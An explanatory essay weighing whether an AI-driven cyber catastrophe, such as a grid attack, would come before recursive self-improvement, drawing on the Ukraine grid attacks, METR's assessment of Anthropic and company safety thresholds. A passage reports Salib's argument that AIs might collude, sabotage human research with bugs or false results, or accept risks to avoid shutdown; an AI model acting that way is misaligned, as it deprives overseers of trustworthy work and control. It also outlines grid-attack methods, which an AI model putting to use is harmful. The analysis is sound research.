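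The second attack, on December 17, 2016, was smaller. It affected one substation near Kyiv, and power returned after just over an hour, SecurityWeek reported. The attackers used Crashoverride, malware that could send commands to the substation's equipment by itself. According to Lee and Conway, work that had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015 took 45 seconds. The attackers could also have used the malware at other substations with the same kind of equipment.

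Even so, *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a 2017 analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, predicted that using the malware at many sites at once would cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days, not weeks. The malware cuts off power by opening breakers, which people can close again.

The attackers may have wanted to do something harder to reverse. According to a later Dragos paper, they also tried and failed to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line before a fault can damage the equipment. Operators had kept the 2015 power cut short by quickly restoring power by hand. If the relays had been disabled this time, hurrying to do the same might have sent power through unprotected equipment, which could have damaged it and caused a longer power cut.

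### Models of worse attacks

Nobody has used a cyberattack to black out a large region for weeks, so estimates of the damage come from models. One of the best known is *Business Blackout*, published in 2015 by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, attackers infect power station control rooms in the northeastern United States and make 50 of the region's nearly 700 generators overload and burn out. This is enough to destabilise the grid and leave 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC without power. Some get it back within a day, while others wait for weeks. The blackout costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

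The blackout in the Lloyd's scenario lasts longer than anything Dragos expected from Crashoverride because the attackers destroy equipment. The key assumption is that they can wreck 50 generators before operators notice and shut the rest down. Stuxnet also broke machines, but its makers needed years to attack a single plant. Attacking 50 generators would be much easier if the power stations used the same control equipment.

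Lee and Conway think infrastructure is moving in that direction. Operators have made their sites more alike for good practical reasons. Pipedream, a set of attack tools that investigators found before anyone used it, can work in many industries, including electricity, gas and manufacturing. Both developments make the Lloyd's assumption more plausible than it was in 2015, although a tool that works at many sites may not be able to destroy a generator at any of them.

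In 2023 Lloyd's modelled a different disaster, an attack on a major payments system that disrupts businesses around the world. It estimated the loss at $3.5 trillion over five years. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so this is less than 1% of its output over the period. The world could survive a loss that size if it were spread evenly. An attack that left one country's people unable to pay for food for a month would be much more dangerous, even if the total cost was lower.

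Models like these are built to estimate financial losses for insurers, so they are a poor guide to mass death. The total can rise by millions of dollars when a factory closes for a week, but it barely changes when someone dies because the pharmacy has no insulin.

### What makes an outage deadly

Most people can get through a day without electricity, but the danger grows as reserves run out. Water may keep flowing from tanks and towers for a while, but the pumps that refill them need power. Hospitals have generators, which need fuel. Petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel, so the trucks that deliver it, along with food and medicine, eventually stop too. Repair crews also need fuel and working phones, so a long outage can delay the repairs that would restore power.

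A hurricane provides some evidence of how deadly this can be. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, some residents waited almost a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than normal died by the following February, out of a population of about 3.3 million. The same death rate among the 93 million people in the Lloyd's blackout would mean:

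93 million × (2,975 ÷ 3.3 million) ≈ 84,000 deaths

This figure is probably too high for an outage that lasts weeks, especially since the hurricane also destroyed homes and roads. Such an outage would be a terrible disaster, but less than half as deadly as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which Richard Posner put near the bottom of his scale of catastrophes. To kill many more people, an attack would have to last longer, affect a larger area, or stop outside help from arriving.

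How long it lasts depends largely on spare parts. Resilient Societies, an American group that campaigns for better protection of the grid, told regulators that some damaged equipment takes "months or years" to replace. Resilient Societies was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to stress the worst cases, but large transformers and generators are certainly not things a power company can buy off the shelf. Suppose a country has 60 spare transformers and can get 10 new ones a month. If an attack destroys 50, the spares are enough, and the delay is only the time it takes to install them. If it destroys 300, the last replacement arrives after:

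(300 − 60) ÷ 10 = 24 months

These numbers are invented, but they show why one attack can be much worse than another that looks similar. Destroying six times as many transformers lengthens the delay from perhaps weeks to two years. Not everyone would wait that long, because engineers would reconnect the most important places first and share out the remaining power.

Each failure is also harder to fix when several happen at once. After a storm, power companies borrow crews and equipment from places the storm missed. An attack on many regions would leave fewer places able to help, and if it also disrupted phones and payments, the repairs would be harder to organise and pay for.

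Households can last longer in an outage if they store supplies. Landymore (2026), in *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*, reports that Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, recommends weeks' worth of cash, food and water, along with a generator, solar panels and a hand-cranked radio. People who prepare for earthquakes already have most of this. These supplies would help whether or not AI caused the outage, but they wouldn't be enough for the 24 months in the example.

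### The cases on the three scales of harm

California's legal threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

| Case | Main harm | California's figures | Global catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Above $1 billion if all losses count | No |
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Apparently below both | No |
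| Ukraine, 2016 | One substation, just over an hour | Apparently below both | No |
| Lloyd's blackout (model) | 93 million people without power, $243 billion or more | Far above $1 billion | Only if it lasted much longer |
| Lloyd's payments failure (model) | $3.5 trillion over five years | Far above $1 billion | Only if essential supplies also failed |

None of the five is anywhere near an existential catastrophe. Even the Lloyd's blackout leaves most of the United States with power, and the rest of the world could send help.

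NotPetya passes the $1 billion mark ten times over if every kind of loss counts. But the law refers to property, and most of Maersk's loss was business it could not do. Its former technology chief put the cost at $350 million, of which only $30 million was for recovery. If that share were typical of all the victims, recovery would have cost:

$10 billion × (30 ÷ 350) ≈ $860 million

That is just below the threshold, so it is debatable whether NotPetya, the costliest cyberattack on record, did enough damage to meet it. The law would not have applied anyway, since no AI model contributed to the attack.

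Theft fits the wording better. Hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance this year, according to the Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026). The loss is more than six times California's figure, but the theft didn't cut off anyone's water or electricity.

### Rehearsals for the day after

Axios reported on October 9 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately planning for the aftermath of an AI disaster (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). They think it would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expect a major event within 6 to 12 months.

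The planning is mostly political and focuses on educating members of Congress before a disaster, because the companies want to influence the laws politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI said it works through a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

These expectations are some evidence of how skilled AI models are, since the companies can test models that outsiders have never seen. They are much weaker evidence of how much harm an attack would do, because an AI executive has no special knowledge of how many spare transformers a power company owns or how long a town's water would last. A "major event" could also mean another attack like NotPetya, which would be enough to start a political crisis.

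### Thirty years of "cyber doom"

Sean Lawson, who studies how people talk about cybersecurity, responded five days later in *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026). He argues that the companies are repeating a script that American cybersecurity policy has followed since the 1990s. In this script, somebody describes a catastrophe as inevitable, assumes that the public will panic, and predicts that Washington will act only afterwards, unless the story frightens officials into acting sooner. Journalists then treat important people's worry as evidence of the threat.

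"The Day After" was the title of a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which 100 million Americans watched. The research organisation RAND later used the phrase for a planning method. In a RAND exercise published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have been the least effective part of Iran's response. He lists other exercises and dramas with names such as Cyber ShockWave, Cybergeddon and American Blackout.

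Lawson complains that a company can use a disaster scenario as marketing, to tell a particular audience a story that benefits the company. For the AI companies, that audience is Congress. He does not object to planning for emergencies, but he adds that appeals to fear often backfire and help nobody.

Lawson is right that the scenarios are not evidence. A company can rehearse an event that will never happen, and a company that wants to influence future laws has an obvious reason to do so. But a self-interested warning can still be true, and several of his examples are exercises that may not have been meant as predictions.

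The thirty quiet years are better evidence, though they rule out less than they seem to. If the risk of a global cyber catastrophe had been 10% every year, the chance of getting through 30 years without one would have been only about 5%:

e^(−0.10 × 30) ≈ 5%

At the 2% annual rate invented for the earlier calculation of which catastrophe comes first, the chance would have been about 55%. The record therefore gives good reason to reject very high estimates of the past risk, but it can't distinguish a risk of 2% from one of nearly zero. It also covers attacks that people planned and carried out, so it is useful for the future only if AI does not change the risk very much.

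Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that security experts think familiar security measures and policies can largely control the danger. Maersk's experience suggests that such measures can work, but also that companies may not adopt them. Dividing up Maersk's network would have contained much of the damage from NotPetya in 2017. Its technology staff had already planned a safer network, but the company never built it despite having every reason to, partly because the work did not count towards executives' pay.

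### Robert Lee's objection

In Wilson's article, Robert M. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, argues that AI leaders distract people from real attacks by concentrating on theoretical disasters. (He is the Lee of Lee and Conway, not the Rob T. Lee of SANS who doubted Amodei's botnet.) He thinks the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but "worse than most people realise". Asked about defence, he says that winning is possible but that "we" are not going to win.

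Lee and the other specialists in the article think the urgent problem is that governments and criminals already use AI to help with their attacks. They don't expect a swarm of AI agents to take over the internet or humans to go extinct. Such attacks should worry anyone who runs a power station, but they don't support the claim that a global catastrophe is close.

Figures from the security company Orange Cyberdefense support his doubts about fully automated attacks. It counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average growth of 36% a year. In the first nine months of 2026 it counted 7,500, which would put the full year at 10,000. That would be 41% more than in 2025, only slightly faster growth than before. AI tools may have helped with some of these attacks, but Orange found none that AI ran by itself. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much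 more than defenders*, also reported in September that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, while attacks had not risen to match.

In November, those fixes caused outages that blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries, grounded all US air traffic and disrupted a classified network at the National Security Agency. US officials blamed the rush to update software. So if AI finds flaws faster than people can safely repair them, it can contribute to failures in several essential systems at once without attacking any of them. People fixed these outages, but a similar failure during an attack would be more dangerous.

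### Whether future attackers will resemble past ones

The main reply to the sceptics is that past attackers were few, restrained and human, so the damage they did is a poor guide to how much AI could do.

They were certainly few. Dragos told Congress in 2018 that it was tracking five groups that targeted industrial control systems, and it now tracks more than twenty. Better detection explains part of the increase. AI could raise the number further by letting people attack without a large team. In a recent case that Curi describes, a single hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea, though stealing data is very different from destroying a generator.

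Restraint only partly explains why past cyberattacks did not do more damage. Stuxnet's makers held back to keep their operation secret, and governments generally have reasons to avoid starting a war. But the White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate", and its makers harmed companies in their own country. The 2016 attackers tried to disable the grid's protection and failed. Lee and Conway describe the 2017 Trisis malware attack on industrial safety systems as having "lethal intent". These cases suggest that technical difficulty also limited the damage, and a more skilled AI might succeed where those attackers failed.

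NotPetya is harder to reconcile with the 200 IQ Stuxnet scenario. It spread automatically beyond Ukraine and destroyed data by design, yet it came nowhere near a global catastrophe. The best reply is that it attacked office computers, which companies can replace in weeks. Generators and transformers take far longer to replace, but they are also much harder to destroy.

Past attackers were also limited by the number of people they had. The 2015 attack used about 20 people against three power companies. At the same rate, an attack on 300 companies would need 2,000 people, who would all have to keep the plan secret and act at the right time. Crashoverride showed that ordinary software could replace many of these people once somebody had specified the steps. AI could go further by working out the steps for each new site, so differences between sites would protect them much less.

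There are signs that AI is getting closer to this. In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported on new research and warned that infrastructure operators are running out of time. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). Experts told the Financial Times that the balance between attackers and defenders has shifted most for industrial equipment, because attacks on it used to require specialised knowledge and months of expensive planning.

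This autumn's attack on supermarket freezers is a small example of the harm a cyberattack can do. Hackers changed a setting to raise the temperature in hundreds of French shops at once, to as much as 50°C (122°F), which spoiled food and started fires. The head of one chain, Intermarché, estimated its losses at tens of millions of euros in one day. Nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. Shops could throw away the food and order more because the farms, warehouses and trucks that supply them were still working.

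## AI research done by AI at Anthropic: could self-improvement come first?

The order premise, that a cyber catastrophe would come before recursive self-improvement, depends on how close AI research is to self-improvement. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the company let METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, study how it develops its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

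METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use inside Anthropic and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

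### How METR measured the speed-up

The estimate rests on an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

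The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR could not determine which explanation is correct.

Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from models that Anthropic has not released and outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single large jump with Claude Mythos, after which progress continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

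METR's conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on messier work may have sped up less. This is an important limit on what the index shows about research, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to try. It matters less for hacking, because an exploit either works or doesn't. So the same doubling that brings self-improvement closer has probably brought better hackers closer too.

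### How much of it was due to AI

METR guesses AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It says it could confidently rule out growth in training compute, the usual reason models improve, as the cause. It thinks other factors also contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

One simple way to read the 80% is as a share of the increase in pace, from 1 to 1.9:

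0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate (1.9 − 0.72) instead of 1.9 times.

Readers have to take most of the case for that 80% on trust. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. The redactions include forecasts for future models and an analysis of what might slow the research down. METR kept the right to reveal when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence. It also admits that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own team disagreed about it. METR's judgement is still valuable, because it is a careful outside group that saw the evidence.

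The only public figure from inside Anthropic is that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, warns that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. He still calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. That is a big assumption, since AI may write three lines where a person would have written one, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

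### Anthropic's threshold

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company doesn't think it is close to having. Anthropic relied on the second, which is to make as much progress in a year as it would have made in two at the old pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference.

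The policy applies whether Anthropic observes such a doubling or only expects it. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although the company called that assessment uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the earlier document was about a single model and the filing was about where the research is heading.

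Using expectations makes sense here because benchmark scores arrive only after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. But in the filing, Anthropic does not name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration it expects from them.

Anthropic had come close to the threshold in the summer. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and included a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already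 have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The estimates are too uncertain to date the crossing to a particular month.

The policy also requires that the trend, if it continues, seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. This condition matters more for the order premise than the doubling does. A speed-up that causes further speed-up is roughly what recursive self-improvement means in its looser sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. On that definition, the company wrote earlier this year, "We are not there yet."

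### Why a doubling is not yet a runaway loop

Research at Anthropic could permanently double in speed without leading to runaway self-improvement. Runaway self-improvement would require each gain to make the next one come sooner, and several things make that difficult.

Computing power is one of them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for overall progress to double. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each had supplied half of past progress. If the computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

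(1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2

Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. For simplicity, Cotra assumes the two matter equally. If a lab has no extra computing power for experiments, its rate of discovery grows only with the square root of its labour, so going three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, she estimates that it requires four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster. Her final guess is that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelve times some Anthropic staff have informally reported.

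If she is right, a tenfold increase in labour has doubled progress. That is an enormous gain for Anthropic, but it also shows that much of the extra effort is wasted while the supply of chips for experiments stays the same.

Experiments also take time. In a ten-day research project, people might spend six days thinking and programming, then wait four days for a training run. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 days. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take four days, so it could be at most 2.5 times as fast. A lab also eventually has to train its next large model, which takes far longer than a trial run.

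AI could get around some of this by choosing better experiments. Suppose an AI chose experiments so well that it needed only half as much computing power for the same progress. In Cotra's simple model, that would be equivalent to having twice as many chips for experiments, and would speed up discovery by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 1.4.

Even with better experiments, people would still choose what to work on. Anthropic found in its own data that Claude did well on clearly specified experiments but that "large performance gaps persist" in choosing goals. The company thinks this gap in judgement separates today's AI from a system that could build its own successor. Picking a good experiment for a given problem is a step towards that judgement, but a senior researcher also has to decide which problems deserve computing power.

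Diminishing returns may matter most in the long run. Suppose every step of progress makes AI twice as good at research. Whether the next step comes sooner depends on how much harder it is than the last. The table uses invented numbers and starts with a step that takes 12 months.

| Work needed for each step, compared with the one before | Length of the fifth step | Total for five steps |
|---|---|---|
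| 1.5 times as much | 4 months | 3 years |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 5 years |
| 3 times as much | 5 years | 13 years |

Only the top row describes a runaway loop. In the middle row, AI does more of the research every year, but progress never gets faster. The difference between these rows corresponds to whether *k* is above or below 1 in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. We can't tell from one observed doubling which row Anthropic is in, because all three begin with AI that speeds up research.

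METR looked for signs of the lower rows and found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. The details are redacted. Chan and Huamani also quote METR's finding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

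Forecasters read this evidence differently. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. These forecasts correspond to constant yearly rates of about 11% and 33%, and the 20% rate invented for the earlier calculation of competing risks lies between them. If the rate for a cyber catastrophe stayed at 2% a year, the chance that it came first would be about 16% using Erdil's forecast and 6% or less using Kokotajlo's.

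Recent forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. That is a reason to take the shorter estimates seriously. But a forecaster who was too cautious about the first doubling could still be right that the next one will be harder.

### Would an AI build its own successor?

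Perhaps an AI that could improve itself would decline to, as AlexMennen suggested. In Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that a more capable AI is as dangerous to the AI that builds it as it is to people. (He uses words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a system with goals would act.)

His example is an AI that runs a paper clip factory. To get more steel, it builds a more powerful AI and tells it to collect the world's supply. The new AI starts taking apart the hardware the first one runs on, and destroys the first AI when it tries to switch the new one off. The first AI needed to align its successor, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

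Copying its goal into the successor might not help. If the goal is to maximise the paper clips that "I" produce, each system will count only its own, and they will compete for the same steel. Even if both were trained to pursue the same goal, training can leave an AI pursuing something that was only correlated with that goal in the past. The first AI might value collecting steel, while its successor discovers that aluminium makes cheaper paper clips.

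Salib then asks which ability an AI would gain first. Recognising the danger seems easiest, since most people can follow the argument. Improving an AI is harder, and aligning the improved version is harder still. If AIs gain the abilities in that order, they will understand the risk before they can improve themselves, and will wait until they have solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off for a while once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

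This would strongly support the order premise. An AI that refuses to improve itself could still be an excellent hacker. Salib accepts that such systems might hack, deceive people or control weapons, with dangers on the scale of nuclear war or pandemics. He wants regulators to pay more attention to these other risks if self-improvement is less likely than people assume.

One reply is that many upgrades carry little risk of creating a rival. An AI could move to faster chips, add memory, use better software tools, or run temporary copies that it deletes after each job. It could change itself in small steps and test each one. Salib thinks the safest upgrades are also the least likely to transform what an AI can do. He also doubts that backups would help much, because a version whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals. But several safe improvements might add up to a large one,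 and an AI that expected people to shut it down might accept a risk it would otherwise avoid.

The stronger objection, which also applies to AlexMennen's version, is that people will build the successors anyway. Anthropic only needs Claude to write the code and run the experiments it is assigned. Salib considers this, and suggests that AIs could work together to resist further progress more easily than humans can, for instance by showing each other their code. They might even sabotage human research by adding bugs or producing false results. But METR found a speedup at Anthropic, so AI has so far made its successors arrive sooner. Salib's prediction could still come true with more capable systems, since today's models may not have stable goals to protect.

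### The debate over starting the loop

The computer scientist Conitzer describes a small experiment of this kind in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He asked an ordinary commercial AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so after a single prompt. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many kinds, with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, mainly because an ordinary user gets so little computing power. The experiment is only a weak test of Salib's argument because the new model posed no threat to the AI that trained it.

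Conitzer considers the danger from AI hacking "undeniable" after the incidents of the past year, but the direct evidence for recursive self-improvement is thinner. In October he joined a group of researchers who met to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start the process. Their suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities first to making sure an AI would not send probes across the universe. He concluded that they had completely different outcomes in mind. The loop might fizzle out, or it might produce a "supercharged" version of current AI that hacks systems with ease but stays in the digital world, AI that runs factories and armies of robots, or AI that people can't understand at all.

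He also uses game theory to examine why companies might start a loop that they believe is harmful. Suppose starting it brings a company a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of 0.75 to each of two rivals. If both start, the damage adds up. The numbers show what one company gets:

| | Its rival starts | Its rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| The company starts | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| The company waits | −0.75 | 0 |

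This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each company does better by starting whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both waited. The game changes if the damage is 1.5 and a second loop adds no further damage, for example because either loop would destroy everything. A company should then wait if it expects its rival to wait, but if it expects its rival to start, it may as well start too and get the benefit. Conitzer compares this to neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable, who both light candles because each assumes that the other will.

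The payoffs are made up, and a real company chooses more than once. But the second game suggests that the date of self-improvement depends partly on what companies expect of each other. An agreement that each company could verify might delay self-improvement by years without changing the technology. The agreement would do much less to delay a cyberattack by someone who already has a capable model.

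### A hacking model from an accelerated laboratory

The AI used in a cyber catastrophe could be a model that doesn't improve itself, even if the laboratory that made it is using AI to build better models. A criminal who downloads a model gets the product of AI-assisted research, but not the researchers, the chips or the next model. The catastrophe would then come before the attacking system had improved itself, but it may come after self-improvement had begun at the company that made it.

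Whether the catastrophe came first would depend on where one decides that self-improvement begins. Suppose it happened in January 2027.

| Self-improvement begins when... | Situation in November 2026 | Would the catastrophe come first? |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps with any AI research | Under way since at least 2025 | No |
| AI causes most of a doubling in a lab's progress | Probably true at Anthropic | Probably not |
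| AI builds its successor without people | Not yet, as far as anyone has reported | Yes, unless this changes very soon |
| AI far surpasses every human expert | Not yet | Yes |

So far, AI's help has mostly made dangerous models arrive sooner, and a model that can break into a power company would have come without it. On the reading of METR's estimates used above, AI added about 0.72 years of progress at the old pace in the year to October 2026. Without that help, Anthropic would have reached its current level roughly seven months later. If AI kept adding progress at this rate for two more years, the gap would grow to almost two years, and it would be much harder to call the model's hacking skill independent of self-improvement.

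In one respect, AI is further along in hacking than in AI research. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in July without anyone directing them, while METR found in the autumn that AI still couldn't carry out the most important parts of model training alone. This gives some support to AlexMennen's suggestion that AI might become good at dangerous things before it is good at designing AI.

AI companies' greater access to AI makes self-improvement more likely to come first. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that these companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power. A company can therefore use a new model for research months before an outside attacker gets anything as good. That delay disappears if somebody steals the model, or if the company loses control of it during a test, as OpenAI did.

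Self-improvement could also come first but stall at Conitzer's "supercharged" stage. An attacker using the resulting AI would have a 200 IQ Stuxnet, and the power company's engineers would face the same attack whether or not the AI had improved itself.

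## What safety policies guard against first

AI companies' safety policies treat hacking and AI-driven research as separate dangers. Each policy sets thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the company's top threshold for hacking. Ten weeks later, on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research.

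### The thresholds at three companies

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from 2025.

| Company | Threshold for hacking | Threshold for AI-driven research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | AI could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI |
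| OpenAI (top level) | AI can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | AI fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | AI could help attackers do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards | AI could speed up AI research to potentially destabilising levels |

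Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, which is surprising given what Claude Mythos 5 did in the British test. Its other thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, and AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it. Once AI research speeds up enough, the policy recommends that a developer show that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, has become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. This would cover a catastrophic cyberattack, but only indirectly, and a company could build a model that is very good at hacking before its research had sped up enough to meet the threshold.

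In an example from Anthropic's policy, more computing power and better methods each normally give a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold together. Doubled progress would then fit two such years into one:

9 × 9 = an 81-fold gain in one year

OpenAI's top threshold for research, a fivefold speed-up, is much harder to reach than Anthropic's, a doubling. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The two companies measure progress differently, but a laboratory in that position could probably meet Anthropic's threshold without coming near OpenAI's.

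### What happens when a company reaches one

Meeting the research threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training models. Under its policy, the company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans to run ambitious security projects, test its models' goals systematically and publish risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed.

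The policy recommends stricter measures for the industry, such as controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic says it can't commit to these on its own, because if a careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and a later update says only that the company remains free to pause.

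OpenAI reached Critical, the higher of the two levels for hacking in its framework, before it had fully worked out how to respond. A model rated High, the lower level, needs tighter security and, before public release, safeguards against misuse. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, notes that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical.

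OpenAI then had to work out that response in a few weeks. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Later that month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and the rating was for hacking, not self-improvement.

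Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, once a model reaches a critical level. A governance body inside the company has to approve the safety case before general release, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company policies. For models that reach a critical level in research ability, Google DeepMind (2025) extended this review to large-scale use inside the company. That makes sense, because a model can speed up AI research without being released.

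The April version also merges the categories for AI research and for misaligned AI, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis. The analysis calls the update an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. At the end of November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company's judgement may soon matter a great deal, because the company itself decides whether such a leap counts as "potentially destabilising".

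### Plans to slow AI-driven research

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of Anthropic's founders.

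The statement is about AI research, not hacking. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement doesn't call for a pause, and its argument is that no company or country can slow the research down alone. Conitzer's game illustrates the same problem.

In his September essay, which also contains his botnet forecast, Amodei proposes three steps toward a slowdown. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that others could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with their governments helping where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

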